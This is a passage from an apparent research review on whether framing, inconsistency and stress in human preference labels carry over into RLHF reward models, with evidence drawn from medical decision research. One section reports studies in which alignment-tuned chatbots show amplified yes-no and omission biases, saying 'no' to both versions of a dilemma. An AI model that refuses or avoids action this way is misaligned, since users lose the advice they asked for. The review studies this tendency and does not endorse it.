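The shift in the reactor pair also counts as a framing effect only if the two prompts are equivalent, and one researcher made that judgment. One version mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, which are different safety failures. In the app pair, one person asks about finding weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". An annotator could reasonably consider the second request riskier.

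The way Li and colleagues created the prompts is another reason for doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from completely harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. If both reactor prompts came from the same original, they had told the model to make one more harmful than the other.

These comparisons are therefore weaker evidence of framing effects than the experiments on gain-loss framing. Simple arithmetic shows that "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" are equivalent, but no calculation can show that two requests about a reactor are. Rewording a request can also change its tone, detail and apparent intent at once, so even a real effect would not show that annotators respond to whether an outcome is described as a gain or a loss.

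Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 15 people to see whether the pattern appeared elsewhere, asking them to score two pairs of reworded prompts. The average score shifted by 17.7 points across the pairs, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. It is hard to see how the averages could have moved so far if only two people made large changes, so the survey adds little to the case for framing.

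### Consistency and severity

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the annotators sampled for it scored it above 50. The more consistent half of annotators also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more lenient.

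However, this analysis did not use repeated or reworded prompts to measure consistency. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's scores within the theme / variance expected for a random set of the annotator's scores

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within the theme as in general. But prompts about self-harm can range from requests for help to requests for instructions, and a good annotator should score them differently.

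Suppose two annotators score the same five self-harm prompts. One gives 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, ranking the prompts in the same order. The variances of their scores are 50 and 800. If a random set of five scores from either person would have a variance of 1,000, the ratios of actual to random variance are 0.05 and 0.8. The second annotator therefore counts as far less consistent, and also gives lower scores on average (60 instead of 90). In the analysis, this would count as evidence that inconsistent annotators are lenient, although neither annotator has contradicted themselves.

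When an annotator scores nearly everything in a theme close to 100, those scores can't vary much. This could produce part of the reported correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score. Dividing by the annotator's general variance corrects for some of this, but not if harmless prompts from other themes keep that variance high, as in the example.

Results from the paper's statistical model are further evidence that the ratio depends heavily on the prompts. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance that annotators' characteristics left unexplained, while differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%. Themes would differ in this way if some contained a wider range of prompts.

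The 18.6% is uncertain as well. According to the paper's appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the inconsistent half. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them. Some verdicts would also change by chance, because the researchers drew only five annotators at a time and Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the changes were related to consistency.

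### Carelessness and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattentive annotators do not account for most of these results. They report that the inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and gave sensible scores to clear-cut items. Inconsistency also varies with the wording and type of content, which they say carelessness alone would not explain.

The reply rules out annotators who ignored the task, but not brief lapses in attention. Li and colleagues placed three checks among the prompts, each telling people to give a score in a certain range, and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. Someone could pass all three and still misread a prompt. Half of the participants finished the session in 65 minutes or less, including 60 questions about their values and personality, so a typical participant spent less than half a minute on each prompt.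 People may also be more careless with some kinds of content, such as greetings, so inconsistency that varies with content could still come from carelessness.

Another objection is that better statistics could handle the problem, for example by extending the Bradley-Terry model with terms for each annotator's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available, but argue that the four categories need different treatment. A developer should discard answers from people with no opinion, improve the question when people construct their preferences, fix a task that causes errors, and keep genuine preferences. A model that treats all variation in answers as noise around one true score can't separate these cases.

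That argument is convincing for ordinary preference data, because each person usually judges a pair only once. Their other argument is that standard noise models work poorly when errors are biased toward leniency. This is true in principle, but the evidence for the leniency comes from the inconsistency ratio, so this argument is weaker.

### When annotators don't notice a swapped choice

People may be unreliable at reporting their own preferences, even just after expressing them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted an experiment on "choice blindness", the failure to notice that someone has switched the option you chose. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After half of the choices, a new page asked the participant to explain their choice and displayed the answer under a heading that said they had selected it. On four of these pages, Wu had secretly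 substituted the answer they rejected.

Participants did not point out 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. One participant chose an accurate explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When Wu then showed them the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, they praised it for being specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that people remember their choices poorly or don't check them carefully. It doesn't show that recorded labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swaps and a developer would have stored the original clicks. The task also made swaps easy to miss, because the page showed only one answer, without its original label, whereas many professional annotation tools keep both answers on the screen.

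The written reasons suggest that people kept more of their original preference than the 91% implies. Sixty-nine reasons matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, 42 matched the swapped one, and 71 were too vague to match either. These counts are approximate because language models did the initial sorting. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and decided not to mention it.

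The result means that developers can't rely on asking annotators whether the wording influenced them. Someone who can give reasons for a choice they never made could just as easily give reasons for a choice that depended on a word like "died". But poor memory also makes repeated questions more informative, because people can't just copy their earlier answer.

### Stress and other working conditions

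An annotator's preferences could also change while the presentation stays the same. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that people who work under prolonged stress, or read a lot of distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose a way to check whether working conditions affect labels, but present no new data.

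Averaging over more labels from the same workplace would not remove even a modest effect of this kind. If 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall share choosing it rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 percentage points. If the two answers were otherwise equally popular, a fitted Bradley-Terry model would assign the comforting answer a reward higher by ln(53/47), or about 0.12.

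Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The correlation makes the 3-point bias harder to measure but does not cause it.

Nobody has measured this correlation among people who compare model answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of distress comes from content moderation, where workers look at violent or abusive material all day. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for validating answers grows as annotators see more distressing content, but only a company with detailed records of its annotators could test it. Their other predictions, about how different models respond to upset users, are easier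 to test from outside, but a developer might have made a model comforting on purpose.

Annotators' stress could easily be mistaken for a framing effect. If a developer rewrites the instructions in the same week that annotators start a batch of prompts about suicide, any change in their choices could come from the stress or the new instructions. Randomly assigning annotators to the old or new instructions in the same week would separate the two effects.

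### What a dataset would have to record

PRISM contains some accidental repeats, and PluriHarms contains some rewordings. A developer needs both in the same task to separate framing from noise. Annotators would judge some pairs of answers twice with the same question and others once with each of two wordings. The developer would randomize which pairs get a reworded question and which wording comes first.

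Suppose annotators compare an answer recommending surgery with one recommending drugs. When they answer the same question twice, 10% switch from surgery to drugs and 10% switch the other way, so 20% switch because of noise. When the wording changes from "keep more patients safe" to "put fewer patients at risk", 22% switch to drugs and 8% switch to surgery. The framing effect on the group is the net movement toward drugs, 22 − 8 = 14 points. If 15% had switched each way, the new wording would have made individual answers less stable without moving the group.

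The developer would have to store more than the prompt, the answers and the choice. Each row would need:

- a code for the annotator, and a link to any earlier judgment of the same pair
- the exact question, layout and response scale, including where a slider starts and whether the annotator moved it
- the position of each answer, and any other answers on the screen
- the time and the place in the session
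- the annotator's recent workload, breaks and exposure to distressing material

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that outside researchers often get the time of each label, but can't count on annotator codes and usually get nothing about workload or exposure.

Repeats need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a 5% repeat rate would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is only enough to identify very erratic annotators. If someone repeats their choice 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Noise is much easier to measure across a group, because 100 such annotators would provide 2,000 repeats and reduce the standard error to about 1 point.

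## Do reward models learn the effects of how the question was asked?

A reward model receives only the prompt and the answers, so the way raters were asked can change its scores only if it led them to choose some kinds of text more often than they otherwise would have.

### Which effects can reach the score

Suppose annotators compare answers A and B, and their choices depend on how good the answers are, whether each one describes outcomes as gains, and which one comes first. A Bradley-Terry model with these influences is

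log-odds of choosing A = r(A) − r(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B)) + p × s

Here r is the reward the developer wants to recover. The feature f is 1 for an answer worded as a gain and 0 for one worded as a loss, and b is the log-odds that gain wording adds. In the position term, s is 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, and p is the strength of the position effect.

A reward model can learn b because f is a property of the text. The scores that best fit the data are r + b × f, so every answer in gain terms gets a bonus of b. No score can reproduce p × s, because position is randomized and can't be inferred from the text. Its only effect is to shrink the learned differences (from 1 to 0.87 in the earlier example).

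With b = 0.5, annotators comparing two equally good answers would choose the gain version about 62% of the time, and the reward model would score that version 0.5 higher. A developer who used the reward model to choose between the two would then get the gain version every time, not just 62% of the time.

Answers usually differ in quality as well as wording. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the gain wording adds a bonus of 0.5 to the score. With one answer of each wording, the developer keeps the gain version about 64% of the time. With 32 of each, the developer keeps a gain version about 77% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the figures are 76% and 93%. The bonus matters more in a large set because the best answers tend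 to be close in quality, so 0.5 is enough to decide between them.

Reinforcement learning can amplify the bonus too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the model that this training approximates:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × reward)

β sets how much weight training gives to reward relative to staying close to the original model. A reward bonus of 0.5 for gain wording multiplies its odds by exp(0.5β). If the original model used each wording half the time, the trained model would use gain wording 62% of the time with β = 1 and 92% with β = 5.

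There is good evidence that reward models learn features of the text in this way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compares a reward model trained on a baseline dataset with one trained on the same data plus a few pairs in which only the preferred answer contained a list. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the mixture, but they raised the share of comparisons in which the reward model favored a list from 51% to 77.5%. The same number of pairs would probably have a smaller effect in the case of framing, because framing would change only some of the labels, whereas the added pairs all favored lists. But the result suggests that a bias can matter even if few pairs contain the feature, and pairs that contrast survival and mortality figures would also be rare in a general dataset.

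To measure such a bias, researchers can change one feature of an answer and compare the scores. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes this method for several features, including length, where a concise answer is padded with redundant phrases. Researchers could test gain-loss framing the same way, by replacing "90 of 100 patients are alive" with "10 of 100 patients have died" and seeing how much the score changes. This would show whether the reward model favors one wording, but not why.

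### A question that never changes

The effects of annotator instructions are harder to study because a developer often gives everyone the same instructions. If the wording makes annotators give more weight to warnings, their choices reflect only the total weight, so nobody can tell how much of it came from the wording. The same problem affects any data collected by presenting the question in only one way.

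Developers usually test how often a reward model predicts labels held out from training. This would not show whether the model had learned the effects of the question's wording, because the annotators who gave those labels answered the same question. A model that had fully learned the wording's effects would predict the labels better than one that had not. Comparing two public datasets with different instructions wouldn't isolate these effects either, since the datasets would probably also differ in their annotators, prompts and answers. The developer needs labels for the same pairs under a second wording, with the wordings assigned at random.

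If each annotator sees one of two wordings and the data doesn't record which, the wording becomes what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training combines the contexts by Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

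This can put the wrong answer first. Suppose answer A gives firm advice, B gives the same advice with warnings, and C is mostly warnings. Annotators who see a neutral question provide 60% of the labels and rank the answers A, B, C. The other annotators see a question about risk and rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
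| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted model scores B about 0.31 higher than A and so predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although A actually won 60% of their comparisons. Without C in the data, A would score ln(60/40), or 0.41, higher than B. The result of mixing two questions therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the dataset, and isn't simply a compromise between the two questions.

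### Classifiers trained on five layouts

*Annotation Sensitivity* reports an early randomized test of whether the effects of a task's design carry over into a trained model. The researchers randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts for labeling the same 3,000 tweets. Annotators decided whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Each layout produced three labels per tweet for each question.

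| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The layout clearly affected the labels, but reversing the order of the two questions within a tweet changed the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 points in the 2022 study by Beck and colleagues. The single screen produced the lowest share for both questions, perhaps because some annotators ticked one box and moved on without considering the other.

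The researchers then trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 of the tweets for training and 750 for testing, and repeated the training ten times with different random seeds. They compared the classifiers' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between layouts, alpha ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language. The predictions therefore depended to some extent on which layout the training labels came from.

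The layout may not have caused all of the difference. Each layout had its own group of about 180 annotators, and two groups using the same layout would also have produced somewhat different labels. Without comparing two such groups, nobody can tell how far below 1 alpha would have fallen from the change of annotators alone. For hate speech, the predictions also agreed much better across layouts than the most common labels for each tweet, which had an alpha of only 0.48 to 0.60. Training seems to have averaged out much of the disagreement about individual tweets.

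The classifiers were not best at predicting labels from the layout they were trained on, although they should have been if each had learned the standard that went with its layout. The layout of the test labels seemed to matter more than the layout of the training labels, at least on one of the two performance measures. This suggests that some layouts produced labels that were easier to predict, perhaps because the annotators were less tired. The result is only moderate evidence that the classifiers did not learn these standards, because the test labels were noisy and a small change in standard could easily go unnoticed.

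The results also can't carry over directly to reward models. A layout that makes annotators more likely to call any tweet hateful will have the same effect on a classifier trained on their labels, but adding a constant to every answer's reward doesn't change the preferences a Bradley-Terry model predicts. The differences in the table could largely be uniform shifts like these. A reward model would inherit an effect of layout only if the layout changed which answers people preferred, for instance by making insults count for more than factual errors.

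### Reward models trained on ratings and on choices

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings of single answers and another on choices between pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced the labels because the human labels described earlier were too few for training. The experiment can therefore show that the feedback format affects a reward model, but not that reward models learn such an effect from human labels.

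The researchers used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new prompts. They then measured how often the selected answers beat those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. People judged the answers in two ways, by choosing between them and by rating them separately. The table gives the gain in win rate over unselected Alpaca answers, in percentage points.

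| Training labels | Gain when people chose | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

When people tested the results by choosing, training on choices looked twice as good as training on ratings, but the two were about equal when people tested by rating. A developer who tested only with choices might conclude that choices were the better training data, when part of the advantage came from testing in the same format.

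The two kinds of training data also differed in how they were filtered. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its preference changed. They dropped ties, which made up 47.1% of its choices, before training. This removed many of the unstable labels, while the ratings had no such filter. Cleaner labels could explain why the model trained on choices did better when people chose, but it should then have kept its lead when people rated. The training method also differed, since the ratings model learned to predict a score and the other a winner. Bansal and colleagues report that the pattern remained when they converted the ratings into pairwise preferences, so the method is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

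Chance is harder to rule out. The choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when people chose and trailed by 0.7 points when they rated, a difference of 6.6 points. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to about 2 points, so the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points if the four win rates were independent. The true standard error is probably smaller because the same prompts were used throughout, and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern as a judge. These results suggest an effect, but its size is uncertain.

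### What happens when labels are wrong

An experiment by Wu bears on how much damage framing would do if it changed some labels. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of them. One model was based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

Wu measured the average reward margin, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, on unaltered test pairs. The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and when 32.6% were wrong for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

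Simple algebra explains why the two measures diverge. If annotators choose A with probability P and a share s of the labels is swapped at random, the recorded probability is

P′ = s + (1 − 2s) × P

As long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped, an answer that wins more than 50% of the time still does, so a well-trained model ranks the answers correctly but learns smaller gaps between them. With 16.3% of labels swapped, a 95% preference becomes an 80% preference, and its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.41. A 60% preference becomes 57%, and its log-odds fall from 0.41 to 0.27.

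A developer who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Wu found that the loss also affected best-of-n selection. At the extreme of 50% swapped labels, a reward model trained on clean labels rated the corrupted model's pick from 64 answers no higher than a random pick. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

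Random swaps imitate framing poorly, however, because they favor no particular kind of text. Suppose 1,000 pairs of equally good answers each have one answer in gain terms and one in loss terms, and each version wins 500 times. Swapping 10% of the labels at random would leave the split at about 500 to 500. If a frame instead moved 100 labels from the loss version to the gain version, the split would be 600 to 400, and the reward model would learn a bonus of 0.41 for gain wording. Accuracy might not fall, since the test labels would normally contain the same bias.

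Wu also found that swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those of the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, swapping the small-margin pairs reversed the model's preference in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin pairs. Since presentation is most likely to decide the label when two answers are close, framing would do more harm than we would expect from its frequency.

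The result is surprising because, in Bradley-Terry training, a pair changes the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. A wrong label on an obvious pair should therefore have more influence than a wrong label on a close one. Researchers should repeat the experiment with different datasets before building on it.

Wu also found that the correlation between an answer's length and its reward model score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. The swaps seem to have weakened the other signals and so increased the influence of length, a crude one, since random swaps can't teach a model to score long answers higher.

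### "Best" and "worst" in the prompt

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for framing effects in ten finished, open reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, they gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score every token (a word or fragment of text) in its vocabulary as an answer. The vocabularies contained about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

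They compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are. When the prompt asked for the best thing, differences among positive words affected the scores more than differences among negative words. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, but only five models showed the reversal.

Christian and colleagues compare this to the way people look for merits when choosing and for faults when rejecting. The comparison is loose, because "love" is a sensible answer to the "best" prompt but a strange one to the "worst" prompt. The wording also changed in the prompt itself rather than in the annotator's instructions.

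The researchers suggest that asking annotators which answer is better, but never which is worse, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. That could matter for safety, since a model needs to distinguish harmful answers from merely unhelpful ones. But none of the experiments compared reward models trained on the two questions, so this remains a hypothesis. The reversal in half of the models is weak support at best, because it shows that a change of prompt can be enough to make a model more sensitive to negative words.

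### Preferences that come from pretraining

Reward models usually start as language models already trained on a huge amount of text. If medical writers tend to use survival figures when the news is good, a reward model might favor those figures before it is trained on any annotators' choices. Christian and colleagues found a hint of this in 2025. Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones, though how common a word is should have little to do with whether it is a good answer. For the "worst" prompt, the pattern held in eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was.

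In the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues tested the idea directly by training pairs of reward models with the same preference data and settings. One model in each pair started from Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers then compared how the models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", with how they ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

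The Llama models ranked the achievement words higher and the Gemma models ranked the relationship words higher, as in existing reward models built on the same two families. The gap was widest at the start of training and then narrowed. With about 77,000 preferences, it stopped narrowing a third of the way through training and never closed. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences or more, and even that was not enough for the gap between either family and models based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences still differed strikingly, though their developer had used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

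The words came from answers to one-word questions, so the study provides little evidence about long medical answers. But it does show that identical labels can produce different values. Pairs about medical risk are probably a small part of any general dataset, far fewer than 100,000. If a base model already favors gain wording, there may be too few relevant labels to change that preference.

Filtering the preference data may not remove such a tendency either. In *From Lists to Emojis*, removing every training example that contained a pattern did not completely eliminate the reward model's bias toward that pattern. The leftover bias could come from pretraining or from other features in the remaining examples that tend to accompany the pattern.

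A reward model's preferences can come from pretraining, so it is risky to attribute them all to annotators. If a model scores survival wording 0.8 higher than mortality wording, for example, 0.3 of that gap might come from the base model and 0.5 from the annotators. To measure the effect of the question, a researcher could train a second reward model from the same base model, using labels that people gave under a different question. If the second model's gap were 0.4, the change of question would account for the difference of 0.4, whatever the base model contributed to both. This assumes that the two influences simply add together, which may not be true when there are few labels.

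### Answering "no" to both versions of a question

Evidence from chatbots suggests that later training is a source of at least one wording effect. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked people and language models about moral dilemmas with the question worded in opposite ways. In one dilemma, someone on an important call has a roommate with a serious problem, and the question is either whether to leave the call and help or whether to stay on the call. Anyone who answers "no" to both versions gives contradictory advice.

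In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the wording changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. For the four language models, the yes-no bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. The models also had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing) than people did.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. The Centaur result suggests that tuning alone isn't enough to produce the biases. Maier concludes that they were caused by efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behavior, as Dolan (2025) reports in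 *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*.

This is evidence against pretraining as the source of the yes-no bias in Llama, but it doesn't show that preference data caused it. Turning a model into a chatbot also involves training on example answers, which could teach it to be cautious. The comparison covers one family of models, and it measured a language model's answers rather than a reward model's scores.

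Preference data could still have contributed even if annotators had no yes-no bias of their own. The people in the study answered the dilemmas themselves, while annotators judge what a chatbot should say. Someone who would leave the call might still prefer a chatbot that advises against drastic action. If "no" often appears in cautious answers and annotators often prefer those answers, a reward model can learn to favor the word itself. Reinforcement learning could then amplify a small extra reward for "no" into a large bias. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by examining the labels.

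Other wording effects in chatbots are even harder to trace. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 language models a dilemma in which option A was always safe and option B was fatal unless enough others also chose it. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the text emphasized the individual's survival, and in 68.8% when it emphasized that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

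The shift ranged from 10 percentage points in DeepSeek's models to 100 in Mistral's. These companies differ in their pretraining text, their preference data and much else, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. Wang and Zhang describe the study as observational. The two texts are also not quite equivalent, since only the first states outright that anyone who chooses A will survive.

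### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign annotators to two wordings of the same question, have both groups judge the same pairs of model answers, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels. The tweet study randomly assigned people but trained classifiers rather than reward models, and Bansal and colleagues trained reward models but used machine-generated labels. A search of one preprint archive found no study that randomly assigned human annotators to different frames and trained separate reward models on their judgments of language-model answers, though one may exist elsewhere.

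The closest study is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Researchers randomly assigned people to different elicitation questions and learned a reward function from each group's preferences, but the people compared segments of a simple sequential task instead of written answers. The study shows that the experiment is practical. It is still unknown whether a reward model for a chatbot would inherit a gain-loss effect from its annotators, and how large the inherited effect would be.

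## Which elicitation designs reduce these effects in medicine?

Developers can improve elicitation before knowing whether reward models inherit framing effects. Medical researchers have tested several designs on patients and the public. Some change how the survey presents the facts, and some change the choice people are asked to make. Others, such as repeated questions, only help researchers detect unreliable answers.

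### Survival and mortality together

The most direct remedy for gain-loss framing is to give both versions of a figure, as in "90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die", so readers don't have to work out the missing number. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on surveys about medical devices, *Patient Preference Information*, recommends giving both figures where possible. Its example is a 20% chance of adverse events alongside an 80% chance of none.

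Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of framing as gain versus loss on understanding and hypothetical treatment choices*, studied 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. Each person saw survival curves (how many patients were still alive over time), mortality curves (how many had died), or both, then decided whether they would have preventive surgery in three hypothetical scenarios with different benefits. In two of the scenarios, people who saw only mortality curves were significantly less likely to want surgery than people who saw only survival curves or both.

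The people who saw both curves therefore chose much as the survival group did, and their choices did not clearly fall midway between the two frames. The mortality group also made more mistakes about what the graphs showed. Some of the framing effect may have come from misreading, as in Macchi and Zulato's experiments, and the survival curve may have helped by giving people a graph they could follow. If so, the people who saw both made better-informed choices. But a developer can't assume that showing two frames produces a neutral judgment.

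In a survey, the remedy adds only one number for each outcome, though a description with 13 outcomes would then contain 26 numbers. It is harder to use with preference data, because a language model writes the answers and annotators judge its wording along with the content. A developer who wants annotators to judge only the medical advice could show both figures in a panel beside the answers.

### Charts and consistent numbers

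A chart can reduce framing effects by showing both the part and the whole. Someone told that 10 out of 100 patients die can also see the 90 who survive. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2010), in *How to reduce the effect of framing on messages about health*, tested this on nationally representative samples of 492 people in the United States and 495 in Germany. Participants judged a medical risk described as either a chance of surviving or a chance of dying. The wording had more effect on people who were poor with numbers. Pie charts and bar charts almost completely removed the effect, but icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some in a different color, reduced it less.

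The result for icon arrays is somewhat at odds with FDA's 2016 guidance, which suggests combining the arrays with percentages and verbal frequencies. But the guidance concerns comprehension as well as framing, and a format can help with one more than the other. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic also measured how large a risk seemed, and people could judge a risk consistently but still choose different treatments.

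In *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, Gamliel and Kreiner (2013) found that adding a picture of the same one-sided information reduced the framing effect only marginally, as did giving both outcomes in words without a picture. The effect disappeared when the words and the picture each showed both outcomes. These results don't support the general claim that any chart removes framing, and they cast doubt on the simpler remedy of adding the missing number to a sentence. Giving both outcomes in words and in a picture looks more promising than either change alone.

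Standards for patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help patients choose a treatment, reflect some of this research. The checklist of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards collaboration includes showing probabilities in both positive and negative frames. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*, the 2021 update by Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, recommends giving numbers over a set period with a clear denominator, and using the same format for every option.

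The FDA gave similar advice in 2016. It told researchers to avoid fractions, decimals and changing denominators, and not to rely on words such as "low" and "high", which people interpret differently. It also preferred absolute to relative figures. "Halves the risk" describes both a drug that lowers a risk from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 and one that lowers it from 400 in 1,000 to 200 in 1,000, but the first helps only one person in 1,000 and the second helps 200.

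Using the same format for every option prevents one treatment from looking better because its description mentions survival while the other's mentions death. It does not prevent the effect Quaife and Chiandet found, in which loss wording on both options made people give effectiveness more weight. Showing both frames for both options addresses that problem better, although none of these trials measured how it changes the weights.

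### Reasons before the choice

Another approach is to have people write down their reasons before they choose, which may draw attention to considerations that the wording left out. In *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008) gave 102 people three medical scenarios with outcomes described in terms of survival or mortality. They found a framing effect among people who simply chose, but not among those who first did this kind of exercise.

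The study is too small to show that the exercise removed the effect. With about 25 people for each combination of wording and exercise, the difference between two percentages near 50% has a standard error of about 14 points in any one scenario. Averaging over the three scenarios reduces this error, but by less than tripling the sample would, because the same people answered all three. A moderate framing effect could easily have gone undetected in the group that wrote first.

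There is also evidence that careful thought alone doesn't prevent framing effects. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. The two groups were about equally susceptible when each person saw only one frame, but those who enjoy thinking hard were more consistent when they saw both. Extra thought seems to help when people can see that the two frames describe the same thing, which is another reason to show both.

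Writing reasons takes a lot of time when annotators make hundreds of comparisons, and it can introduce another effect. In Mayer and colleagues' computer game, a questionnaire before the choice reversed the position bias, so a developer who asks for reasons should still randomize the order of the answers.

### Reducing order effects

In *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010) tested for order effects in a real decision aid. The 663 participants were women at high risk of breast cancer, who could take tamoxifen to lower that risk but might suffer side effects. Women who read about the drug's risks first thought more favorably of it than those who read about its benefits first, so the later information seems to have had more influence.

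The order effect disappeared among women who also received information about their chances of other illnesses. This context may have given them a standard for judging the figures, so they relied less on what they had read last. That explanation fits Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues' finding that people struggle to use a clinic's success rate when they have nothing to compare it with. The evidence comes from one trial that varied several features at once, and replication would make it more convincing.

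Putting risks and benefits in one table could also reduce order effects, because readers can move between the rows instead of relying on memory. The tamoxifen trial isn't evidence for this, because it removed the effect by adding context. Combining too much in one display may confuse people. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* lists a 2024 article whose title reports that separate displays for each outcome improve comprehension in discrete choice experiments more than a format that integrates several. A table with one row per outcome would be compatible with both ideas.

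Surveys can also randomize the order, which keeps the bias from consistently skewing the data in one direction, though each person's answers are still biased. Balancing the order is slightly better in small samples. If software picks one of two orders at random for each of 20 people, the split will be 13 to 7 or more uneven about a quarter of the time, while a balanced schedule gives each order to exactly ten people. Both methods take almost no extra work once the software supports them.

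### Practice and pretesting

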